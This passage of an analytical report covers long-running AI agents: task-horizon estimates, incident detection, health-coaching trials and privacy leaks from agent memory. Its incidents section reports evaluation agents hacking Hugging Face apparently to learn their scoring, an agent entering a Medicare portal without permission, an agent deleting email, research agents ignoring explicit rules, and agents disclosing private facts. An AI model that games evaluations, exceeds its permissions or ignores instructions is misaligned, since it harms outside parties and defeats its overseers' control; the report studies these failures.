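Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these company records contradict the benchmarks. He calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the tools the agents use.

Naam compares these with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. Extending that relationship to newer models gives a horizon of about six hours for Google, 41 times the estimate from its records, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the estimate from its records.

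Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Naam accepts this and estimates that newcomers could take up to ten times as long as experts. Even divided by ten, benchmark-based horizons would be about three times as long as OpenAI's records imply and about four times as long as Google's records imply.

Lee points out that office work is also messier than a benchmark, because tasks are often connected to other tasks and the goal may change along the way. This supports Naam's view, but some failures in company records are also due to the request, such as when a researcher asks for an experiment that can't work.

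Faulty requests affect the measured horizon most at high success rates. If 20% of tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and we could learn almost nothing about its ability from its measured horizon. Naam's adjustment is therefore necessary, but its size depends on an estimate of how many requests were faulty.

The two success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. The calculation below uses the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its own data. It treats every task in a group as having the group's middle length on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second.

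| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% matches Naam's, but partly by luck, because Naam's includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. It is also sensitive to the inputs. If agents had succeeded in only 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would rise to 36 minutes, so worse results on long tasks would make the agents look better on short ones. Assuming that 15% of requests were impossible would also raise it, to 33 minutes. OpenAI's results for shorter tasks would give a better estimate than a curve drawn through two points.

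Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A fixed 33-fold gap would matter less, because it amounts to five doublings. If horizons in real work doubled every four months, they would reach the predicted level in under two years.

The rough calculation supports Naam at the 80% threshold, where the horizon hardly changed in seven months. At 50%, it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the benchmark trend. Agents seem to have become much better at tasks they used to fail while remaining unreliable on fairly short ones. A forecaster who wants to know what agents can sometimes do could therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same records as an owner who wants to know what to trust them with.

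Naam's main point survives these corrections, although the factor of 33 is too uncertain to rely on. Benchmarks overstate what agents do in these companies, and a precise estimate would need human times from people who know the work. The 80% threshold is also the more relevant one for a continuing job, which consists largely of short tasks. The coach's weekly revisions would take a person about 20 minutes each. If the coach got only 80% of them right, about five of the 26 would need correction. (Coaching may well be easier for an agent than AI research, so this is only an illustration.)

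### Six days on someone else's question

Records from a company's own staff can't show what happens when the person setting the task doesn't know the agent's limits. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test that avoids this problem. The researchers chose two unpublished AI papers and asked each paper's authors to write down their main research questions. They gave agents these questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for model fees and computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

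The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and found that an early decision can shape a long run. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length.

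The agents' own reviews had identified many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their results instead of returning to an earlier idea. The share of errors that an agent's own checks catch may therefore overstate the share it corrects. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the budget for model fees spent, so a lack of time or money can't explain the failures.

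Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Six days is still short for a long-running agent, but the agents had time to change course and didn't.

### How long incidents went unnoticed

An agent that fails a research task usually wastes time and money. Incident reports describe agents that did things their operators had not allowed. With a long-running agent, how quickly someone notices matters as much as the cause, because the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

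OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers an attack in which agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI established only on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible.

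METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Similar cheating complicates METR's own measurements, but this time it harmed an outside company. The incident lasted only days, so it shows how quickly many agents can cause harm together rather than how one agent deteriorates over months.

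OpenAI then shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also strengthened the environments and extended its monitoring. Other research continued under tighter controls.

Restrictions on one model moved much of the work to others. On August 7, OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model because of evidence about its hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. The same could happen in any business that pauses an agent, because staff who depend on it will probably give the work to another agent, which may have the same fault.

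In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which it had paused an internal model built for long tasks after the model acted against its instructions. A pause is easy in a laboratory, where the work can wait. If a company paused the running coach in week 15, just after the runner had resumed training, the runner would be left with an unfinished plan for returning from an injury. A long-running agent needs a safe state to stop in, such as a cautious default schedule and a message telling the user that no one is adjusting it.

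In Australia, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and nobody discovered it for weeks. Viewing a record improperly doesn't damage anything, so the people affected have no reason to complain. To detect it, someone has to compare the access log with the agent's permissions. A company could run that comparison automatically every night, which would reduce the delay from weeks to a day for any access that the rules clearly forbid.

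The email incident that Wang and colleagues recreated happened because compaction had dropped an instruction to ask first. An owner can notice deleted email only by looking for one of the missing messages, so an agent that tidies an inbox every night could remove a year's receipts before anyone needed one. A mail service that requires the owner's confirmation for every deletion would prevent this, even if the agent had lost the instruction.

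These cases differ too much for an average delay to be meaningful. They do suggest that detection depends on whether the harm reaches someone able to notice it. Unlike a company whose systems are under attack, a patient whose record an agent has opened has no staff watching for intruders.

### Incidents without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of work done. Suppose a company reports 10 incidents one year and 20 the next, while its agents work 11 times as many hours. Incidents per hour have fallen by more than 80%, although twice as many people may have been harmed. The rate is useful for judging the agent, and the count is useful for judging the total damage.

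Companies often publish relative changes instead of absolute rates. Google says that its later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, triggered almost 80% fewer alerts for serious violations of instructions during its teams' coding work, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). That could be a fall from five alerts per hundred sessions to one, or from five per million to one. After the fall, an owner running ten sessions a day for 180 days would expect 18 alerts in the first case and practically none in the second. Google's figure for cheating on a coding benchmark is easier to use because it is an absolute rate, with Carbon attempting to cheat 0.4% of the time.

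The number of alerts also depends on the monitor. Fewer alerts may mean that the model behaves better, that it misbehaves in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, or that someone raised the alert threshold. Planting violations to test the monitor would help distinguish these explanations.

Recent incident counts tend to be too low because incidents take time to discover. OpenAI's researchers used agents 11 times as much in October as in May. If use grew at a steady rate over those months, incidents rose in proportion and each took a month to discover, a count made at the end of October would miss about 40% of the incidents since May. Most of the missed incidents would involve the newest models, making them look safer than they were. Companies could correct for this by publishing the dates when each incident began and was discovered, and by updating old counts.

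Self-reporting adds another bias, because each company decides what counts as an incident, how hard to look and when to publish. A company with good monitoring may appear worse than one that never checks, and ranking companies by disclosed incidents would penalise openness. OpenAI has released more about its agents' failures than most of its rivals, which is one reason Naam mainly criticises OpenAI and Google and uses little data from Anthropic.

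Finally, incident counts depend on what people allow their agents to do. An agent without access to a bank account can't make a wrong payment, and an experienced user may never give it that access. If users grow confident after several months without problems and grant more permissions, serious incidents could become more frequent even though the agent hasn't changed. A company that ran the coach for thousands of people would therefore have to record which permissions each runner had granted and compare failures among runners whose coaches could take the same actions.

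## Health and wellness assistants: what trials and tests show

Several companies now sell health assistants that resemble the running coach. OpenAI announced its version in January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July, it opened a revised version to users across the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can now draw on a user's health data in any conversation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records*.

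Google's Health Coach left its public preview in May, after more than 500,000 people had tried it. It costs $9.99 a month, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice*. The makers of the Oura ring and the WHOOP band also have chat assistants.

OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* and Google's help pages describe what the two main products can do:

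| | Health in ChatGPT | Google Health Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Data it reads | Apple Health, records from supported US medical providers, and laboratory results | Fitbit and Google devices, other apps, and medical records (at first only in the US and Japan) |
| What it remembers | Facts from conversations, and a profile of conditions, medications and family history | Information that the user shares, which it saves automatically |
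| What it does unprompted | Sends updates when new records arrive or when it detects a trend | Posts comments and guidance in the app |
| Plans | Can write one in a conversation | Sets weekly fitness targets and adjusts them for travel or a sore knee |

ChatGPT can turn a remark in a conversation into a memory, but it doesn't create memories directly from data synced from a user's devices. A runner's distances would come from Apple Health, while the calf injury would be a memory or an entry under current conditions. The runner can mark the condition as over in the settings or ask ChatGPT to do it. If the runner forgets, the assistant may have the same outdated note that misled the running coach.

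The assistant can't write to Apple Health or to a doctor's records, so a wrong entry in its own profile doesn't spread there. But it can share information through other connected services, for example by sending a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI says extra safeguards check whether such sharing matches the user's request.

Unprompted advice can annoy people. A reviewer at Android Authority saw a new entry from Google's coach every few hours. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reports that an update in August let users hide the coach. Android Authority reports that Google has also acknowledged that its flexible weekly targets don't fully suit people who want more structure. The company planned to bring back structured weekly schedules in some form, and to fix stale data and figures that differed between screens.

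Answering questions about data is much easier than managing a plan for months. An assistant can answer "Did I sleep worse in March?" from the records, and the user can check the answer the same day. To manage a plan, it has to act on facts nobody asked about, and weeks may pass before it's clear whether it chose well. Health in ChatGPT mostly answers questions, with some unprompted updates. Google's coach comes closer to managing a plan, since it starts with a conversation about goals and obstacles and then builds a plan. No published trial seems to have followed users of either product for months.

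### Programmes that choose when to prompt

Health researchers were testing automated coaching before chatbots could hold a useful conversation. They developed the just-in-time adaptive intervention, a health programme that decides from current data whether, when and how to prompt a person. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a "decision rule" links the person's situation, which might include the weather or their heart rate, to an action.

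HeartSteps, a program that encourages inactive adults to walk, is one of the best-documented examples. At five times of day that the user chooses, it checks whether the person is available. Someone who is already walking gets no prompt. Otherwise it may suggest a short walk suited to the weather and the place, and then it counts the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

The researchers tested these prompts in a micro-randomised trial. In this kind of trial, each person is randomly assigned to get a prompt or not at every decision point, rather than being assigned once to one programme or another as in an ordinary trial. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the first HeartSteps trial had 37 adults and lasted 42 days, which allows for up to 7,770 random choices.

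If *Y* is the number of steps in the next half hour and *A* is 1 when the program sends a prompt and 0 when it doesn't, the effect on day *d* is

*β*(*d*) = E[*Y* | *A* = 1, *d*] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0, *d*]

where E is the average over the moments when people were available. Researchers can fit a straight line, *β*(*d*) = *a* + *bd*, to see whether the effect changes. If *b* is negative, the prompts are losing their power.

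In the results Klasnja and colleagues published in 2019, a prompt added 35 steps to an average of 253 in the following half hour, a 14% gain that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suggestions to take a walk added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to stand up or stretch had no detectable effect. The effect of the walking suggestions shrank over the weeks of the trial.

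Even the average effect is small. Three walking suggestions a day would add about 180 steps, or roughly two minutes of brisk walking. The trial measured steps only in the half hour after each suggestion, so people may have offset an extra walk by moving less later.

Randomising each prompt does isolate its effect very well. Everyone in HeartSteps wore an activity tracker and could look at their own figures at any time. In the later, year-long HeartSteps II, the tracker also displayed fireworks when people reached their daily goal, according to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. Comparing people with and without the whole package would mix the effect of the prompts with these other influences.

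The first trial sent prompts at random times. The second version used reinforcement learning to choose the moments when a walking suggestion was likely to add the most steps in the next half hour. The running coach might use this kind of learned rule to time its evening reminders. But a program could increase steps in the next half hour every day and still leave its user tired of being told to walk. For the third version, Gazi and colleagues are changing the target to people's feelings about exercise, because research suggests that these predict long-term habits better than short bursts of walking do.

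### A year with an automated diabetes programme

The longest rigorous test of an automated coach covers 12 months. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, JAMA, 2025) reports a trial of 368 adults who were overweight or obese and had prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes. The researchers randomly referred 183 of them to an app called Sweetch and 185 to an online programme led by human coaches, who held 16 weekly sessions and then one every two to four weeks.

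Participants succeeded if they kept their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar over about three months, below 6.5% throughout and met one of three other goals within the year. These goals were to lose at least 5% of their weight, to lose at least 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or to lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. The success rate was 31.7% in the AI group and 31.9% in the human group.

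The trial tested for noninferiority, meaning that a new treatment is at worst slightly less effective than the established one. Mathioudakis and colleagues decided in advance to accept the AI programme if they could rule out a success rate more than 15 percentage points below that of the established treatment. The lower limit of their confidence interval was 8.2 points below, so the AI programme met this criterion.

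The 15-point margin was generous. It is nearly half of the human programme's success rate, so a programme that was truly 12 points worse could in principle have passed in a large enough trial. The measured limit is more informative than the pass. It is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 24% for the AI programme, a quarter below the human programme's rate.

#### Referral and coaching

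The trial compared referral to an AI programme with referral to human coaches, and people often don't follow up on referrals. In the AI group 93.4% started the programme, compared with 82.7% in the human group. The review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that completion was also higher with AI, at 63.9% against 50.3%. If everyone who succeeded had started their programme, the success rate among starters would be 34% with AI and 39% with human coaches. That assumption may be wrong, and the people who started the two programmes may differ. But these figures illustrate how an app could match human coaches overall by being easier to start, even if it were slightly less effective for those who started.

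The trial's design favoured the human programme on waiting times. The researchers stopped assigning participants whenever no human-led group was due to begin within 30 days, according to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), so real patients might wait longer. Even so, the median participant began after 26 days with human coaches and 11 with the app, as reported in EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*.

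#### What the AI controlled

The Sweetch app used AI only to tailor notifications, not to hold conversations. It collected data on activity, sleep, location, calendar entries, weight and meals, used these to identify what was holding a person back, such as a full calendar, and chose a notification to address it. A reinforcement learning program then adjusted later messages based on whether the person had acted. Participants could turn notifications off but could not change how often or when they arrived.

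The rest of the package needed little or no AI. Participants received a wireless scale, charts of their weight and activity, lessons, and competitions with other users. The service also involved some human help, since the company's staff could contact participants up to five times to get them registered.

Participants valued the simpler features more. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026), half of the 128 people who answered a survey after 12 months agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, but only 29% said the same of the notifications, the feature most dependent on AI. Notifications may work without people remembering them or recognizing their effect, but the trial gives no direct evidence that the AI's choices contributed to the result.

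To find out whether personalising the notifications helps, researchers would need to compare the same app with personalised notifications and with randomly chosen ones. Studies that test an app's components separately are rare, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*. A micro-randomised trial, in which the app occasionally sends a random message instead of the one it selected, could have run inside the larger trial at little extra cost.

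#### A year of declining use

The median participant opened the app on 98 of about 330 days, and monthly use declined gradually. A third of participants opened it on 49 days or fewer. Those who used it on more than 175 days had odds of success 2.6 times those of the least active third. Lalani and colleagues caution that this does not prove that more use improves health. More motivated people may both open the app more often and lose more weight, and people who see their weight fall may enjoy opening the app.

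The typical heavy user was 65, while the typical light user was 52 and had a higher body mass index. An automated programme may therefore be least effective at reaching the people at greatest risk. Opening the app is an imperfect measure of use, though, because someone can read a notification and go for a walk without opening the app.

Participants also missed human contact. EMJ reports that after 12 months, 46.5% of the AI group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the human group would have preferred the automated programme. This may be partly because Sweetch did not converse with users, whereas the human programme included group discussion. A language model could provide conversation, but it is not yet known whether people would value it as they value a coach or a group.

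### Trials of language-model coaches

There is much less evidence for coaches that do hold conversations. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* covers 11 studies, of which only the Sweetch trial was randomised. Only two of the studies evaluated conversational chatbots. Both were small and mainly measured whether people used the chatbot and found it useful. Two others tested systems that worked with continuous glucose monitors and found short-term improvements, but neither had a comparison group.

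A broader review by Hallock and colleagues, cited in *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, found eight randomised trials and 13 observational studies of AI coaching platforms. Between 57% and 92% of participants stayed to the end, and programmes that combined AI with human coaches did particularly well. Most of the studies were short and the figures cover many kinds of software, so they can't show how long people would keep using a language-model coach alone.

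Two randomised trials from 2025 tested language models more directly, but neither lasted as long as the running coach's assignment. Researchers at Stanford University built Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach, and gave 54 people either the full app or a version without the language model for four weeks. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, but the people with the coach reported enjoying exercise more. This was a demanding comparison because the control group also had an app for setting goals and tracking activity. With only 54 people, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

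The other trial, by Heinz and colleagues, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot trained by their group at Dartmouth College. The 210 participants were adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. They either used the chatbot for four weeks or went on a waiting list, and the researchers followed up after eight weeks. Symptoms fell more in the chatbot group. But people on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing out, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of having something to talk to. Staff also monitored the conversations, which few companies could afford to do for every user of a commercial product.

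### Expert ratings of single answers

Most published evidence on large companies' health models comes from experts grading the models' answers. In *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (2025), Google researchers adapted a Gemini model to interpret data from wearable devices. It scored 79% on multiple-choice questions about sleep medicine and 88% on questions about fitness, while samples of human experts averaged 76% and 71%.

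The same researchers then wrote 857 case studies, each with about a month of one person's data, and asked specialists to rate the model's advice. The model did about as well as the experts on fitness but still did worse on sleep, although the extra training had narrowed that gap.

Google's *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) tested a system of three cooperating agents: one analysed data, one supplied medical knowledge and one did the coaching. Health experts and ordinary users spent about 1,100 hours making more than 7,000 judgments across ten tasks, and they preferred the combined system to a single agent. The evaluation was unusually large, but each judgment took only about nine minutes on average.

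Nine minutes is enough to judge whether an answer makes sense, but not whether the running coach's plan works. A specialist can read the plan for week 20 alongside a case summary that mentions the calf injury, and tell whether the plan suits an injured runner. But because the injury is in the summary, the coach doesn't have to save that fact and find it again, which long-running agents often fail to do.

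A rating also doesn't measure what the user does next. A sleep specialist may give full marks to advice to go to bed an hour earlier, but that advice may have no effect on someone who works night shifts. To help that user, the coach would have to learn from the first few failures and suggest something else.

### Independent tests of ChatGPT Health

Soon after OpenAI first released ChatGPT Health, doctors at the Mount Sinai health system in New York tested it. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, covering 21 areas of medicine, and presented each in 16 versions, such as with or without a relative who played down the symptoms. They compared the urgency that ChatGPT Health recommended with doctors' judgments and published the results in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

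The assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with breathing that was about to fail, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When relatives played down symptoms in borderline cases, its recommendations changed, mostly to less urgent care.

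The 52% applies to these written cases and isn't the share of real emergencies that the assistant would miss. The doctors chose which emergencies to include, and a set with more strokes would have produced a better score. A patient might also add details in a second message, and OpenAI has changed the model and the product since then. The study is still a serious warning for any assistant that sends unprompted updates, because a reassuring message may stop someone from seeking help. Engadget reports that a pastor is suing OpenAI over an alleged error of the same kind, claiming that the advice led to a delay in treating a blood clot in the lung.

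In the other well-known test, in January 2026, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. When Fowler repeated the question, the grade ranged from F to B.

One person's data can't show how often such assistants are wrong. However, the variation between answers is a fault whoever is right, because the data had not changed between questions. An assistant with this fault would be poorly suited to following someone over time. If it graded the runner every month, a rise from F to B might reflect better health or just another run of the model. A fixed formula would avoid this if it produced the grade and the language model only explained it.

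### Noise, recovery and dropout

#### Noisy sensors

Health data fluctuate for reasons unrelated to coaching. Suppose a runner's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of an hour, and the nights are independent. The difference between two weekly averages then has a standard deviation of about 32 minutes. Even if the runner's underlying sleep pattern hasn't changed, the second week will average at least 20 minutes more sleep per night about 27% of the time. A coach that praises every such improvement will often be responding to random variation.

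The more measurements an assistant tracks, the more false trends it will report. If it tracks 20 measurements, each with a 5% weekly chance of a false alarm, it will report one false trend a week on average. Requiring stronger evidence before the assistant sends an update would reduce false trends, but the assistant would also take longer to report real changes.

Measuring devices and their software also change over time. Google says that new software made its sleep-stage measurements 15% more accurate, according to Android Authority. After such an update, a coach comparing this month's deep sleep with last month's may mistake the change in measurement for a change in the user's sleep. HeartSteps had to replace its wristband between versions because the original was no longer available. An assistant that keeps records for years should store which device and software version produced each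 number.

The Sweetch trial measured its outcomes independently of the app. Trained staff weighed participants and tested their blood, and participants wore a separate activity monitor for a week each month. Companies that report improvements measured only by their own app offer weaker evidence.

#### Recovery without help

People tend to start a health programme when something is wrong, and many would have improved anyway. Someone who downloads a coaching app after an alarming blood test will probably get a better result next time, partly because an unusually bad reading is often followed by a more normal one.

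Alive-PD, an automated programme for people with prediabetes, used fixed algorithms to set weekly diet and exercise goals, which it sent by email, web and phone. In a six-month trial, HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points in its users and by 0.18 points in people who received only their usual care, according to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*. Without the comparison group, the company behind Alive-PD could have claimed the full 0.26 points, more than three times the 0.08-point difference between the two groups.

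The same problem affects the Sweetch result. Both groups received a programme, so the trial can't show how many of the 32% would have succeeded with neither. One way to succeed was to lower HbA1c by 0.2 points, only slightly more than the average fall under usual care in the other trial. The human-led programme does have strong evidence behind it, since similar programmes reduced new cases of diabetes by 41% in an analysis of 16 studies that Abusamaan and colleagues cite. But a noninferiority trial assumes that the established programme benefits its own participants as much as it did those in earlier studies, which the earlier results can't guarantee.

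Recovery is an even bigger complication for the running coach. Most calf strains heal within weeks, so nearly every runner whose coach cancels three weeks of training will be running again by week 14, with or without good advice.

#### Dropout

If researchers study only the people who keep using an app, even a useless app can look effective. Suppose 100 people start using one, and 30 improve on their own. If 80% of those who improve keep using the app but only 40% of the others do, 24 improvers and 28 others remain at the end. The company can truthfully report that 46% of its long-term users improved.

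Mathioudakis and colleagues guarded against this by counting everyone they had assigned to a programme, including people who never started. The later analysis of how people used Sweetch is more vulnerable because it includes only 151 of the 183 people in the AI group, leaving out those without results at 12 months and those who began certain medications. The survey reached 128 people, or 70% of the original group, so it provides little evidence about why people gave up.

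Studies of HeartSteps also had to deal with missing data. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* leaves out users who never interacted with the app, which reduces the 37 to 27. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses only ten participants from the year-long trial, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. Such choices make sense for studying how behaviour changes within a person, but the results may not hold for people who lose interest. For this reason, Gazi and colleagues recommend keeping disengaged participants in the data when building simulated users to prepare the next version of a programme.

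#### Software that changes during the trial

Sweetch's maker could update the app during the trial. It replaced users' ratings of their own meals with nutrition tracking, including from photographs, and added a library of educational material. Participants joined at different times, so those who finished early may have used a noticeably different product from those who finished at the end of 2024. The trial therefore measured the average effect of several versions.

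Gazi and colleagues prefer to make changes only between trials, so that others can repeat the experiment. Commercial assistants change too often for that. If a 12-month study of ChatGPT Health had begun in January 2026, the product's separate health space would have been replaced after six months. Micro-randomisation partly solves this problem, because the program randomly sends or withholds prompts both before and after each update. Researchers can then estimate the effect of prompts under each version, if enough people use it for long enough. The method works less well for benefits that build up over several months, since those may come from more than one version.

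### Who has evidence for months of benefit

Alive-PD has the clearest evidence of a benefit that lasts for months, because its users did better over six months than people receiving usual care. It followed rules its designers wrote in advance. Sweetch, which used a learned rule for notifications, was compared over 12 months with another programme rather than with usual care. In both cases, the evidence is for a complete package focused on weight, diet and exercise. HeartSteps shows that individual prompts can get people to walk more for a while.

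These results don't necessarily apply to a language model that writes its own advice. Alive-PD and Sweetch chose from content that people had prepared, whereas a conversational coach can answer unanticipated questions but can also invent a training plan that nobody has checked. People might stay interested in it for longer, or they might tire of it as they did of the prompts in HeartSteps. The trials so far are too short to show which is more likely.

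Google is well placed to test whether its coach affects users' health, because users of its app can now hide the coach and keep the charts, the sleep data and the watch. With their consent, the company could randomly offer the coach to half of a group of new subscribers and follow all of them for a year, including those who stop wearing the watch. Outside clinics would have to measure weight, fitness and injuries. Since both groups would have the same trackers and tracker updates, any lasting difference would be due to the coach.

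## Risks of agents that keep personal data, and the rules that apply

A trial that measures weight, fitness and injuries would miss several harms that depend on what a long-running health assistant has stored. The assistant might tell an employer about an illness, agree with a user's mistaken belief for months, or save a false statement and act on it much later.

### Private facts in the wrong setting

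Suppose the runner tells the coach about taking an antidepressant. The physiotherapist may need to know this, but the running club's secretary, who only asks whether the runner is coming on Sunday, does not. Labelling each fact as secret or public is not enough, because whether a fact should be shared depends on who receives it.

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different standard, contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow fits depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information describes, the kind of information and the terms on which that person shared it.

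*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) turned this standard into a test for assistants with memory. The test used ten fictional people with about 147 facts each, such as an income, a divorce case number or a blood-pressure diagnosis. A model received all the facts about a person and wrote about 46 messages on that person's behalf, for example to a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. The average message needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to include. GPT-5 labelled the facts by answering as people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and a label counted only if all three agreed.

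The violation score is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once in a message where they don't belong. The completeness score is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes. A model needs to do well on both, since one that reveals nothing would have a violation score of zero but be useless.

| Model (five attempts at each message) | Facts leaked | Necessary facts included |
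|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 58% |

With one attempt per message, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The score can only rise, because a leaked fact stays leaked, and small leak rates add up as errors do in the geometric model. If each fact had a 0.25% chance of leaking in each task, about 9.5% would leak over 40 tasks. A user who checked a few messages would probably conclude that the assistant was discreet.

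With five attempts per message, the share rose to 25.1%. It would have reached about 40% if the attempts had been independent, so some facts leaked repeatedly. Many others stayed private in one attempt and leaked in another.

GPT-5 often chose the right subject but shared too many details. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Stricter privacy instructions reduced leaks but also removed useful information. Adding more facts that were inappropriate to share to its memory increased the number of leaks without making the messages more complete. A coach that saves everything is therefore more likely to disclose something it shouldn't, even if its model never changes.

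The test is limited because the people are fictional, the model writes single messages without tools, and GPT-5 may benefit from having labelled the data. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also criticises the published dataset because many facts make sense only alongside others and a large part has no labels. Some labels were probably left out deliberately, since the averages that Mireshghallah and colleagues give imply that roughly 38% of the pairs of fact and message were too ambiguous to count.

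#### Apps, combined clues and deletion

Agents that work across several apps also disclose personal data inappropriately. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests in a workspace with messages, a calendar, a shopping list and other personal data. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal purchases. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 68% of scenarios.

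Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information in 97% of scenarios and leaked in 98%. Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81% and leaked in 14%. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. The results do show that an agent that is very good at a task can still be very poor at deciding what to leave out.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even if a company keeps sensitive facts out of an agent's memory, harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. A user might give the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another, and later come across a directory that explains the code. Together, these reveal that the user is attending counselling at a particular clinic, which no filter could have recognised when the agent saved the date.

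Yang and colleagues tested 288 fictional cases in which an agent could disclose a secret during a later, ordinary task that didn't require it. A small open model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when it used one of six memory systems, and in 22.9% when it was given the full history. The memory systems leaked less partly because some had lost or failed to retrieve the clues to the secret, so better memory could make this problem worse.

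Users have trouble checking what an assistant has retained about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created accounts for two fictional people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and gave the assistants personal details too unusual to guess easily. Asking the assistants directly revealed about 21 percentage points more of these details than the memory page that users can see. The gap ranged from none for Claude to 35 points for Copilot.

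After Jarin and colleagues deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the deleted details. The average rate was 17.8% for ChatGPT and 2.1% for Claude. These rates are unstable, since Copilot answered 24% of direct questions about deleted details in one set of accounts and 2% in another. In a separate demonstration, Gemini included stored details in emails to outsiders in 31.9% of the cases tested. Some of these details were health information that the conversation hadn't mentioned.

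#### Reducing the leaks

Goel and Gurevych tried three simple measures that cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among attempted tasks, and the agents also included more of the required information. So the trade-off that GPT-5 showed under stricter instructions isn't inevitable. Training can also help. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model leaked about 26% of the facts in the *CIMemories* test after 48 tasks, but less than 5% once it was trained to distinguish appropriate from inappropriate sharing.

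Training a model for other purposes can undo gains in privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that was trained to be more helpful and then included unrequested details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company should repeat its privacy tests after every change to the model, even changes unrelated to privacy.

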